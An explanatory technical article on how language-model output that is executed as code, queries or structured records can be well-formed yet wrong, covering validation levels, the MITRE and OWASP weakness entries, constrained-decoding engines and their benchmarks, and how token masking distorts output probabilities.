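# When Language Model Output Runs as Code, Queries, Configuration or Commands Without a Check of Its Meaning

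## From model text to program input

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing what comes next. People read much of that text, but developers also connect models directly to other software, where the text becomes a database record, a function call, a query, a server's configuration file or a shell command, and takes effect before anyone has looked at it. In *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling*, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes drafting text for a person to review as safer than anything that automatically executes, changes systems, queries databases or sends messages outside the organisation.

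### Sampling on one side, execution on the other

A model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a few digits, a bracket. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

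where *T* is a setting, the temperature. The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a model is writing a customer number and, at a temperature of 1, gives the right digit a probability of 90% and one wrong digit 10%. At a temperature of 1.5, it picks the wrong digit about 19% of the time, and at 0.2, about once in 59,000 draws. This is often a good reason to use a low temperature, but if the most probable digit is wrong, a low temperature makes the mistake nearly certain.

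MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of types of software flaw called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). One entry, *CWE-1434*, covers these settings. Its example is a coding assistant that runs at a temperature of 1.5 instead of the default of 1, which makes it more likely to recommend software packages that do not exist. MITRE suggests 0.2, and warns that even very low temperatures leave a small chance of an invented package name.

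The program that receives a model's output normally gets only characters, without the model's token probabilities. A parser turns the characters into a structure, a validator checks the structure against some rules, and the program carries out whatever the structure describes. A digit the model chose with 51% probability looks the same as one it chose with 99.9%. Some model providers also return token probabilities, which a developer could use. But a token's probability measures how likely the token is to come next in the text, not how likely a payment is to reach the right person.

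### Four levels of checking

A customer writes to a shop that her lamp arrived broken and asks for her €40 back. Her customer number is C-10482. A model reads her message and her account details and writes a refund record in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{"customer_id": "C-10428", "amount": 40.00, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The model has swapped two digits, and C-10428 identifies someone else. Software can check a record like this at four levels, each stricter than the last.

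1. Does it parse? A missing bracket would fail here. This record has all its brackets and quotation marks, so it is syntactically valid.
2. Does it fit the schema or the types? A JSON Schema is a written description of the fields, types and allowed values that a record must have. The shop's schema requires a customer number made of "C-" and five digits, an amount between one cent and €500, and one of three currencies. An amount of "forty" would fail. This record passes.
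3. Do the names in it refer to real things? The program looks up C-10428 in the customer table and finds a customer. (For code, the matching check is whether the functions, packages or table columns exist.)
4. Does it do what the user asked? It does not. A test at this level is a semantic check, and the shop has none, so €40 goes to a stranger and the payment system reports success.

The boundary below the fourth level can move. If the shop also required an order number, it could use a plain database lookup to check that the order belongs to the customer and cost €40. This would catch the swapped digits but miss a record in which the model had picked another customer's number and that customer's €40 order.

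The accepted set contains every output that the receiving software will act on, and the intended set is the smaller group of outputs that do what the user wanted. In the shop's case, five digits allow 100,000 customer numbers, the amount can take 50,000 values, and there are three currencies, so the schema accepts 15 billion different refunds. If the shop has 20,000 customers, the lookup at the third level cuts that to 3 billion, of which the customer asked for one. These sizes don't indicate the error rate, since a decent model puts most of its probability on or near the right record. They do explain why a stricter schema gives only limited protection, since the shop fixes the accepted set when it deploys the schema, while the intended set changes with every request.

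An output outside the accepted set normally causes a loud failure, an error that stops the program or raises a message. A silent error is a wrong output that the software accepts and acts on without any message. The distinction is a little rough. A script can delete files at line 12 and crash at line 40, so the loud failure comes after the damage. Programmers also suppress loud failures, for instance by filling in a default when the currency is missing. And people can still notice a silent error, since the customer who never gets her €40 will presumably write again.

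Constrained decoding, which blocks format-breaking tokens while the model is writing, can remove loud failures at the first two levels. Only experiments can determine whether the outputs that would otherwise have failed turn out right or become silent errors.

Errors that get past the first three levels fall into several overlapping kinds. A wrong value misstates something in the input, such as €400 instead of €40. A fabricated value has no source in the input. For example, the schema requires an order number, the customer gave none, and the model writes a plausible one. A wrong target means that an otherwise acceptable action is applied to the wrong person or thing, as with the refund to C-10428. This is strictly a wrong value in an identifier field, but it is listed separately because it affects a bystander. A missing requirement is something the user asked for that the output leaves out,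 such as a request to cancel the customer's second lamp as well. An unintended effect is something nobody asked for, such as a refund function also closing the customer's account.

Fabricated names should fail at the third level, because a lookup finds nothing. The package example in CWE-1434 describes an exception. A model may regularly invent the same package name, so an attacker can guess the name and publish a malicious package under it. The name then passes a check that only tests whether the package exists. MITRE therefore recommends verifying both that a package exists and that it comes from a trusted party.

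### Why no general check of meaning exists

The shop lacks the information it would need to check automatically that the refund record does what the customer asked. A checker needs her request in a form that it can compare with the record, and the shop has only her message. Somebody could write down precisely what she intended, but the result would be "refund €40 to C-10482", which is the record the model should have produced. A second model could read the message and judge the record, which may well help, but its verdict would also be a sample from a probability distribution.

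Code adds another obstacle, which remains even when someone has written down the intention perfectly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A property is semantic if it concerns what the program computes rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Contains an if-statement" is a syntactic property and easy to check, while "returns the correct refund for every order" is semantic.

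The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If a perfect checker for refund programs existed, it could be used to build such an algorithm. Given any program M, an input x and a correct refund program R, we can construct a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like R. The new program pays correct refunds if M stops, but is incorrect if M runs forever, because it then never pays anyone. Checking whether the new program is correct would therefore decide whether M stops on x. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property, with the roles reversed if a program that runs forever has the property.

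This theorem rules out only a single algorithm that handles every program and never errs or gives up. Mathematicians and proof software can still prove a particular program correct. A checker can also err in only one direction. For example, a compiler may reject every program that could add a number to a piece of text, along with some that never would. Running a program on test inputs gives evidence about how it behaves on those inputs.

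Rice's theorem does not apply to some limited languages. An algorithm can decide whether two regular expressions (patterns for matching text) match exactly the same strings, or whether two simple database queries, which only select rows and join them on equal values, always return the same set of rows. For the full query language SQL, the second question is undecidable. The refund record has no loops or branches, so the theorem does not apply to it either, and a program can check any ordinary condition on its three fields that somebody specifies. A program can often check specific properties of larger artefacts too, for example that no storage area in a cloud configuration is open to the public. Such a check leaves the rest of the request untested.

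### How security bodies define the weakness

Security organisations have catalogued the missing check, mostly with attackers in mind. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", was added in July 2024. It concerns products that call a generative model and fail to ensure that its outputs "align with the intended security, content, or privacy policy". MITRE kept that description in version 5.0 of the catalogue, released in October 2026. The entry covers an honest error only if the error violates such a policy. If the shop has a rule that refunds go only to the customer who complained, the swapped digits break the rule and the entry applies. It does not apply if the shop's policies deal only with abuse, leaks and offensive content, because a refund to a stranger violates none of them.

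MITRE also discourages analysts from mapping real vulnerabilities to the entry, because it may still change and people often misinterpret it. It advises them to look first for an older entry that describes the root cause. MITRE suggests code injection (CWE-94) where a product feeds model output straight into something that parses and executes code, and improper escaping (CWE-116) where the product should have encoded the output. For most cases of prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the model processes, it suggests command injection (CWE-77). In MITRE's view, many of the reported cases look like ordinary injection attacks in which the hostile text arrives through a model. That seems right for attacks, but it doesn't help with the refund, because "C-10428" contains no hostile characters to escape.

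The classification is still unsettled. CWE-1426 appears in both MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* and its *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, two groupings from April 2026, although by their descriptions no weakness should belong to both. MITRE has told analysts to avoid the CWE-1426 label, but some use it anyway. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three cases. One let an attacker bypass a security feature in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. The other two were in the chat software Mattermost, where one flaw revealed when users had read channels and the other allowed data theft through prompt injection. None of the three was a plain mistake by a model, but they are poor evidence of how often plain mistakes happen, because such databases collect security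 flaws and MITRE discourages use of the label.

CWE-1434, MITRE's entry on temperature, comes closer to covering errors that no attacker caused. MITRE defines it by settings that produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs", without mentioning an attacker, and allows analysts to use the entry. But MITRE still places the fault in the settings, and recommends the check on package names in addition to lowering the temperature.

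The other main reference is a list of the ten leading risks for applications built on language models, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of model output before it goes to other components. That wording is broad enough to include the refund, but OWASP's reasoning is about attacks. Because prompts can steer a model, passing its output along resembles giving users indirect access to extra functions. Most of the recommended defences, such as encoding output and using parameterised queries (which keep data separate from SQL commands), neutralise hostile text, but a parameterised query would still accept a customer number that is well-formed but wrong.

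OWASP includes a few scenarios without an attacker. In one, a general-purpose model passes its response unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. In another, a user asks for a query that deletes every table in the database, and the model writes it. The query does what the user asked, so it passes the fourth level if the user's wishes define the intended set, but fails if the database owner's wishes define it. OWASP covers dependence on inaccurate output more generally under a separate risk, overreliance.

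The August 2026 edition of the list gives more weight to errors that no attacker caused. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, while two related entries rose. Excessive agency, now third, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous outputs as well as manipulated ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Misinformation, now seventh, is the closest entry on the list to a silent error. It covers false or incomplete output credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

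According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on incident data. It gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list. Invicti, a security vendor, takes this as a sign that many teams still picture a person reading the model's output, when that output now drives tool calls and production code. Invicti may be right, but the category also includes false statements that misled human readers, so its rank doesn't show how often a well-formed output went straight into a program and did the wrong thing.

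## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

The shop could check each refund record after the model writes it and ask for another if the format is wrong. Constrained decoding instead moves the first two levels of checking into the sampling loop, so the model cannot write a record with a missing bracket or an amount of "forty". Before each token, an extra piece of software called a constraint engine works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record.

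### The masking loop

The developer supplies a JSON Schema or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings. All the strings that the rules permit make up the grammar's language. The engine compiles the rules into an automaton (a set of states with rules for moving between them) or an incremental parser, which reads text piece by piece and tracks its position in the grammar. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop roughly as follows:

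1. The engine updates its position using the text written so far.
2. It returns a token mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden.
3. The model computes its scores as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
5. It draws a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 1, unless the token is the end-of-text marker.

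If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p* is the model's own probability, the new probability of token *i* is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} \text{ if } i \in A, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Constrained decoding allows a token if the text could still be completed validly after it. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the engine must forbid another plus sign, because that would make 2, an even number, one of the numbers in the sum. It can allow another 2, because the model could still finish with "1+221".

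### A two-field record, token by token

Suppose the shop wants only a customer number and a currency, in that order. (JSON doesn't care about the order of fields, but engines often fix it.) Written as a pattern, the language is

```
{"customer_id": "C-[five digits]", "currency": "[EUR, USD or GBP]"}
```

With a plausible vocabulary, generation might go like this. The table leaves out some of the steps where the pattern dictates the text.

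| Text so far | Allowed next, for example | Forbidden, for example | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` or `{"` | `Sure` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `c` or `customer` | `amount` | `customer` |
| `{"customer` | `_` or `_id` | `Name` | `_id` |
| … `"C-` | any one, two or three digits | any letter | `104` |
| … `"C-104` | any one or two digits | any three digits | `28` |
| … `"C-10428` | `"` or `",` | any digit | `",` |
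| … `"currency": "` | `E`, `EUR` or `USD` | `Euro` | `EUR` |
| … `EUR` | `"` or `"}` | `,` | `"}` |
| … `EUR"}` | the end-of-text marker | everything else | the marker |

At the currency, suppose the model gives `EUR` 60%, `Euro` 30%, `USD` 6% and various other forbidden tokens 4%. The mask leaves 66%, so `EUR` rises to 91% and `USD` to 9%. The engine has removed a likely format error. At the last two digits of the customer number, suppose the model gives the wrong `28` 55% and the right `82` 45%. The mask allows both, so the probabilities stay as they were. (Rescaling one token at a time can also distort the odds between whole valid outputs, which is a separate problem.)

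### Why tokens do not line up with grammar symbols

The token `",` in the table both ends a string and separates two fields, while `customer` is only part of a field name. Different sequences of tokens can also produce the same text. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening brackets, which can be one, two or three tokens. The paper worked around this by putting spaces between the brackets in the grammar, but called the fix unprincipled because it depends on the particular tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

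The more general solution treats each token as a string of characters and tests whether the automaton or parser can read all of them from its current position. A vocabulary may have 128,000 tokens, so testing each one from scratch at every step would be slow. Engines differ mainly in when they run these tests.

Outlines does most of this work in advance. It first turns the schema into a regular expression. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how it then converts that expression into a finite state machine that determines the mask. Geng and colleagues measured median compilation times of about 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema. A finite state machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. An engine needs a stack, a running list of everything still open, to do that.

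XGrammar (Dong, 2024) uses a stack and divides the vocabulary into context-independent tokens, which the engine can check ahead of time, and context-dependent tokens, whose validity depends on the stack. For example, a token with two closing braces is valid only if at least two objects are open. LLGuidance, the engine underneath the Guidance library, computes the mask during generation and needs almost no compilation. When the grammar permits only one continuation, as for most of the field names above, Guidance can add the text without running the model. In tests by Geng and colleagues, this reduced the median time per token for function-call schemas from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

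Agents pose a further problem because they switch between ordinary prose and tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function. In *XGrammar-2* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a tag in the model's output triggers the switch to the right tool's grammar. The engine also reuses parts of compiled grammars between requests, and the paper reports compilation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines.

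### From research parsers to "strict" modes

In 2021, Torsten Scholak and colleagues published PICARD, which ran an incremental parser alongside a model writing SQL queries and rejected tokens the parser could not accept. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* generalised the method with grammars for 14 language tasks. One grammar restricted the model to 2.7 million names of people, places and things, and to 888 relations between them.

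Some of these grammars depended on the input. The shop could similarly build a new schema for each request that permits only the logged-in customer's number. The mask would then forbid C-10428, although a program that already knows the right number has little reason to let the model write it. The mask can also check names. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) translated the published specifications of web services into constraints, which eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments from the generated calls.

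In 2023, developers could not apply constrained decoding to hosted models such as OpenAI's, because the providers did not expose the full token probabilities. The providers have since built it into their own services. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that, in the company's tests, output from its August 2024 model with constrained decoding matched the schema every time, while output from an older model matched less than 40% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complicated schemas, so the comparison overstates the effect of constrained decoding.

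Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a similar feature in November 2025, which became generally available in February 2026. Google's *Structured outputs* documents responses that follow a schema for Gemini, and AWS's *Structured output* does the same for models on Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS also let developers mark a tool as `strict`, which applies the schema to the tool's arguments.

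Each of the three model developers supports a different subset of JSON Schema. The shop's limit of €500 needs the keyword `maximum`. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists it as supported, except for fine-tuned models, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* lists it among the keywords Google has added. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists it as unsupported, and the service returns an error if a schema contains it.

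### The exact guarantee

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that when a grammar constrains decoding and generation ends with the end-of-text marker, the output belongs to the language that the engine enforces. This holds because the mask allows a token only if the text can still be completed afterward, and allows the end-of-text marker only when the text is already complete.

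The guarantee therefore doesn't cover output that never reaches the marker. It also covers only the engine's language, which may not be the one the developer intended. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested two grammars on a set of 100 tasks, each with its own schema. A generic JSON grammar gave better results than no constraint, and a grammar made from each task's schema did significantly better still. The researchers had to drop one task because its reference answer repeated the schema, which was valid JSON but not what the task asked for.

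An engine is sound if it allows only valid outputs, and complete if it allows every valid output. An incomplete engine can make the right record impossible to write, and an unsound one can let an invalid record through without reporting an error.

### Output that never finishes

A developer normally sets a maximum number of tokens, and if the model reaches it before finishing a record, the record stays incomplete. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report this in a status field that the developer's program has to check. An incomplete JSON object doesn't parse, so this failure usually produces a visible error.

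A model can also get stuck producing spaces without ever breaking the grammar, because JSON permits any amount of space between its symbols. OpenAI warns that this can happen in JSON mode, an older option that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison in *OpenAI structured outputs*, extends the warning to schema enforcement. He describes failures as "rarer but more catastrophic", with a confused model printing technically valid output until it hits the token limit. A thread about infinite newlines in structured outputs was still active on OpenAI's developer forum in October 2026.

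Refusals are another exception. If a Claude model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the developer's program still receives the status code for a successful web request. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. In both cases, the program can detect the refusal only if its developer wrote a check for it.

### Where the engine enforces less than the schema

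Anthropic does not guarantee that output will match the capitalisation of the values a schema permits. In the company's example, the schema permits "Conversation topic 3" and the model may return "Conversation Topic 3". The response still completes without an error or special status. A program that requires an exact match might then fail to assign the conversation to any topic.

Software between the developer and the model can also weaken a schema. Most of Anthropic's client libraries remove unsupported keywords from the schema and add them to the field's description, where the model can read them but nothing enforces them. Many of the libraries' helper functions then check the finished record against the original schema, but one TypeScript helper for ready-made schemas does not. If the shop used that helper, the €500 limit would appear only in the field's description, and a refund of €4,000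 would go through.

Engines can also have ordinary bugs. In another OpenAI forum thread active in October 2026, users report that a strict schema has no effect on background requests.

### JSONSchemaBench

Geng and colleagues measured these gaps across six engines: Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp, XGrammar, and the services of OpenAI and Google. They collected 9,558 schemas from public software projects, function-call datasets and other sources. They then excluded the GitHub schemas that were too easy or too hard, which left 8,950 for the experiments.

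Each open-source engine had up to 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to produce one record with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A standard validator then checked the record against the full schema. The table shows the percentage of schemas that each engine accepted, followed by the percentage for which it produced a valid record.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
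|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| Google | 86 / 86 | under 1 | under 1 |

The commercial services ran their own models, so their rows are not directly comparable with the rest. OpenAI rejected most of the larger schemas but nearly always complied with those it accepted. Of the largest schemas, XGrammar accepted 69% and produced a valid record for 28%, so it failed on more than half of those it accepted.

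Most of these failures for Outlines were timeouts, which do not show that the engine enforced too little. A single valid record also does not show that the engine would have blocked an invalid one, since the model may have followed the schema without the engine's help.

A second experiment tested the four open-source engines without a model. The official test suite for JSON Schema contains schemas with examples of valid and invalid records, and the researchers fed these records through each engine token by token to see what its mask would permit. For each kind of failure, they counted how many of the 43 categories had at least one case.

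| Engine | Could not compile a schema | Blocked a valid record | Allowed an invalid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar almost never refused a schema, but it enforced less than the schema required in 38 categories. For a developer, this is probably worse than a compilation error, which is visible and normally appears before any record exists, while a missing constraint produces no error. The low counts of under-enforcement for Outlines and llama.cpp are weaker evidence of reliability, because an engine cannot under-enforce a schema that it failed to compile. Guidance's results are stronger evidence, since it passed every test in 13 categories. However, the Guidance project hosts the benchmark's code, so an independent repeat would be useful.

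Developers can easily catch under-enforcement by running an ordinary validator on every finished record, using the original schema. This brings back the retries that constrained decoding was supposed to make unnecessary, but schema violations no longer go unnoticed.

### Later measurements

JSONSchemaBench tested engine versions from late 2024, and its figures for OpenAI are probably out of date. OpenAI's service did not support text patterns or limits on whole numbers at the time, but its current documentation lists both.

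Newer benchmarks still find failures in the providers' services. *ExtractBench* (2026) ran 210 document-extraction tasks through the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For company filings with a schema of 369 fields, none of the outputs were valid, the same result as when the schema was only in the prompt.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three models on 115 tasks based on audio. When the provider enforced the schema, the share of records that passed the format check rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 87% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 87% to 81%, a difference of about seven records, which could be due to chance. Truncated records, refusals and unsupported keywords could each explain why no model reached 100%.

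## How masking tokens changes which valid output appears

Masking tokens also changes how likely each valid output is. Suppose the shop adds a field for the refund reason, and the schema permits `arrived_damaged`, `broken_by_customer` and `changed_mind`. The customer wrote that her lamp arrived broken. Without a mask, the model would write `broken_on_arrival` 60% of the time, `arrived_damaged` 39% and `broken_by_customer` 1%. The schema doesn't permit `broken_on_arrival`, and the model is 39 times as likely to write `arrived_damaged` as `broken_by_customer`.

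But the mask works one token at a time. It allows `broken` as the first token, because `broken_by_customer` starts that way, and the model picks it 61% of the time. The mask then blocks `_on`, so the model can only finish with `_by_customer`. In those cases, the record lists the damage as the customer's fault and passes every check on its form. Lowering the temperature makes this error more frequent, because `broken` is the most probable first token.

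### Local and global rescaling

A developer who asks for valid output presumably wants the model's own distribution with the invalid outputs removed. Let *w* be a complete output made of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, let *P*(*w*) be the probability that the unmasked model writes it, and let *L* be the set of all valid outputs. The distribution the developer wants is

$$Q(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in L} P(v)} \text{ if } w \in L, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

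The sum runs over every valid output *v*, so it is the total probability that the unmasked model writes something valid. *Q* divides the probability of each valid output by this sum, so the odds between them stay at 39 to 1.

Masking rescales at every step instead. It produces a valid output *w* with probability

$$M(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(w_t \mid w_{<t})}{\sum_{a \in A(w_{<t})} P(a \mid w_{<t})}$$

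Here *w*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before token *t*, *P*(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎) is the model's probability for the next token after that text, and *A*(*w*₍<ₜ₎) is the set of tokens the mask allows there. The numerators multiply to *P*(*w*), so masking also divides *P*(*w*) by a number, but that number depends on *w*. Whenever the mask blocks some probability along the way, the divisor gets smaller and *M*(*w*) gets larger. Masking therefore favours outputs that pass through points where the model would probably have written something invalid.

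Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give a small example in which a model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an output is valid if it contains exactly one 1. Each of the eight possible strings has a probability of 1/8. Three are valid, so each of those should have a probability of 1/3 when only valid strings are allowed.

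| Output | Unmasked probability | Share of probability the mask allows at each step | Under masking | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so each has half the probability. Two valid strings start with 0 and share that half, while 100 has the whole other half because it is the only valid string that starts with 1.

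The distortion can be much larger. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grammar that permits 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1, 17 strings in all. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the probabilities for a uniform model. Each valid string should get 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model picks 0 first half the time and the grammar then permits only 00000. The other 16 strings get 1/32 each.

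Park and colleagues also tested the grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which they prompted for a binary string ending in 1. Without a mask, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. With the mask, every string fit the grammar but only 30% ended in 1, because the model often started with 0 and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

The same problem occurs in code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) tested a model on completing a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which raises a matrix to a power. A mask that allowed only existing functions raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%. That call passes a check that the function exists, but it does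 the wrong calculation.

### Expected future grammaticality

To sample from *Q* one token at a time, the software would need to know, for each candidate token, how likely the model is to end up with a valid output after it. Park and colleagues call this probability expected future grammaticality. If *c*(*x*) is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the text *x*, finishes with a valid output, the correct probability of the next token *a* is

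$$Q(a \mid x) = \frac{P(a \mid x)\, c(xa)}{\sum_{b} P(b \mid x)\, c(xb)}$$

where *xa* is the text *x* followed by the token *a*, and *b* runs over the whole vocabulary. Masking uses the same formula but replaces *c* with 1 wherever it is above zero, so a token that almost never leads to a valid output counts as much as one that always does.

In the shop's case, *c* is 1 after `arrived` but 1/61 after `broken`, because 60 of the 61 percentage points the model gives `broken` lead to the forbidden `broken_on_arrival`. Multiplying 61% by 1/61 gives 1%, while `arrived` keeps its 39%. The correct probability of `broken` as the first token is therefore 1/(1 + 39), or 2.5%.

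Probability theorists call this kind of reweighting a Doob h-transform. It conditions a random process on a future event by multiplying the probability of each possible step by *h*, the probability that the event will still happen after that step. Alpay and Senturk, who proved the guarantee about valid output, describe masking in these terms and call *h* a survival probability. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call it future validity in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, and prove that a masking step is exact if and only if *c* is the same for every allowed token.

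This condition often roughly holds. If the shop's model reliably finishes a valid record whichever digit it writes next, masking hardly changes the relative odds of different customer numbers. The risk of distorting the odds is greatest where a forbidden value begins the same way as a permitted one, as in the reason field, or where one choice of token makes a valid ending much harder to reach.

Nie and colleagues measured the gap between *M* and *Q* with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. For Qwen3-8B and small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, but the unmasked model produced a valid string only about once in ten million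 attempts. When the model gives valid outputs so little probability, its preferences among them may not be worth restoring, and a developer might do better to let it draft an answer without masking first.

### Why nobody computes it exactly

Calculating *c* means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10¹⁰² possible continuations. If only the grammar mattered, a program could calculate what follows from each parser state once and reuse the result for every text that leads to that state. But a language model's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so the model may continue two records quite differently even when they are at the same point in the schema.

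Calculating *c* exactly is hard in general, even if the model treats every symbol as equally likely. In that case, the calculation amounts to counting how many strings of a given length the grammar permits. Nie and colleagues use this to prove that the exact calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general.

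Small finite languages are an exception, because a program can list every valid output. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON languages of up to 2,000 strings and eliminated the distortion. They also tried an approximation that takes less computation, using one-token lookahead. It reduced the distance by 14% for brackets, but in one comparison it increased the distance for all three JSON schemas, from 0.575 to 0.622 for one of them.

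### Corrections while the model is writing

The shop's original alternative was to check each finished record and ask for another if it was invalid. This method, called rejection sampling, avoids the distortion and draws exactly from *Q* as long as every attempt uses the same prompt. Adding the error message to the prompt changes the distribution. If the model writes a valid record nine times out of ten, the shop needs 1.1 attempts on average, but it would need ten million for the bracket strings. The other corrections are meant to get close to *Q* with fewer attempts.

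ASAp, the sampling method that Park and colleagues propose, uses its earlier outputs to correct its estimates of *c*. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every allowed token, which is equivalent to masking. After each finished output, it works backward through the tokens, adds up the probability that the mask blocked, and lowers its estimates accordingly. With the uniform model and the 17 strings, drawing 00000 once lowers the estimate for a first digit of 0 from 1 to 1/16, and the next draw follows the correct distribution. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows.

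ASAp's first output still comes from ordinary masking, though, so a shop that needs one record per message gains nothing unless it generates several and discards the early ones. Convergence can also be very slow. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp must discover each invalid sequence before it can avoid it, and that the number of these sequences can grow exponentially with length. Li and colleagues reran ASAp with up to 2,000 samples per problem. It came closer to the model's distribution than masking did on the binary strings, but was slightly farther away on average. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, ASAp was farther from *Q* than masking was on 11 of 14 grammars, although they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it was so slow.

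AdapTrack corrects a single output by going back to replace earlier tokens. In the PyTorch example, the model has written `matrix_` when the mask blocks `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. AdapTrack recalculates the probability of `matrix` as the first token, which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise deletes it and draws a different token. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the correct relative probabilities among the sequences AdapTrack has explored, but it still treats unexplored continuations as certain to be valid.

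The test used 419 functions from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that have longer names in version 2 than in version 1. The mask was given the library version, but the model wasn't. The table shows how often the first answer from one model, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, was right.

| Task | No mask | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 names, constructed examples | 7% | 18% | 55% |
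| Version 2 names, real code from GitHub | 22% | 36% | 49% |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| MBPP, short programming problems | 67% | 67% | 71% |

The researchers designed the TensorFlow tasks to trigger the problem, so the last two rows are a better guide to ordinary code, but their results are less consistent across models. On MBPP, two of the four models did best without a mask, which Li and colleagues attribute to a type checker that rejects some valid programs.

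### Corrections prepared in advance

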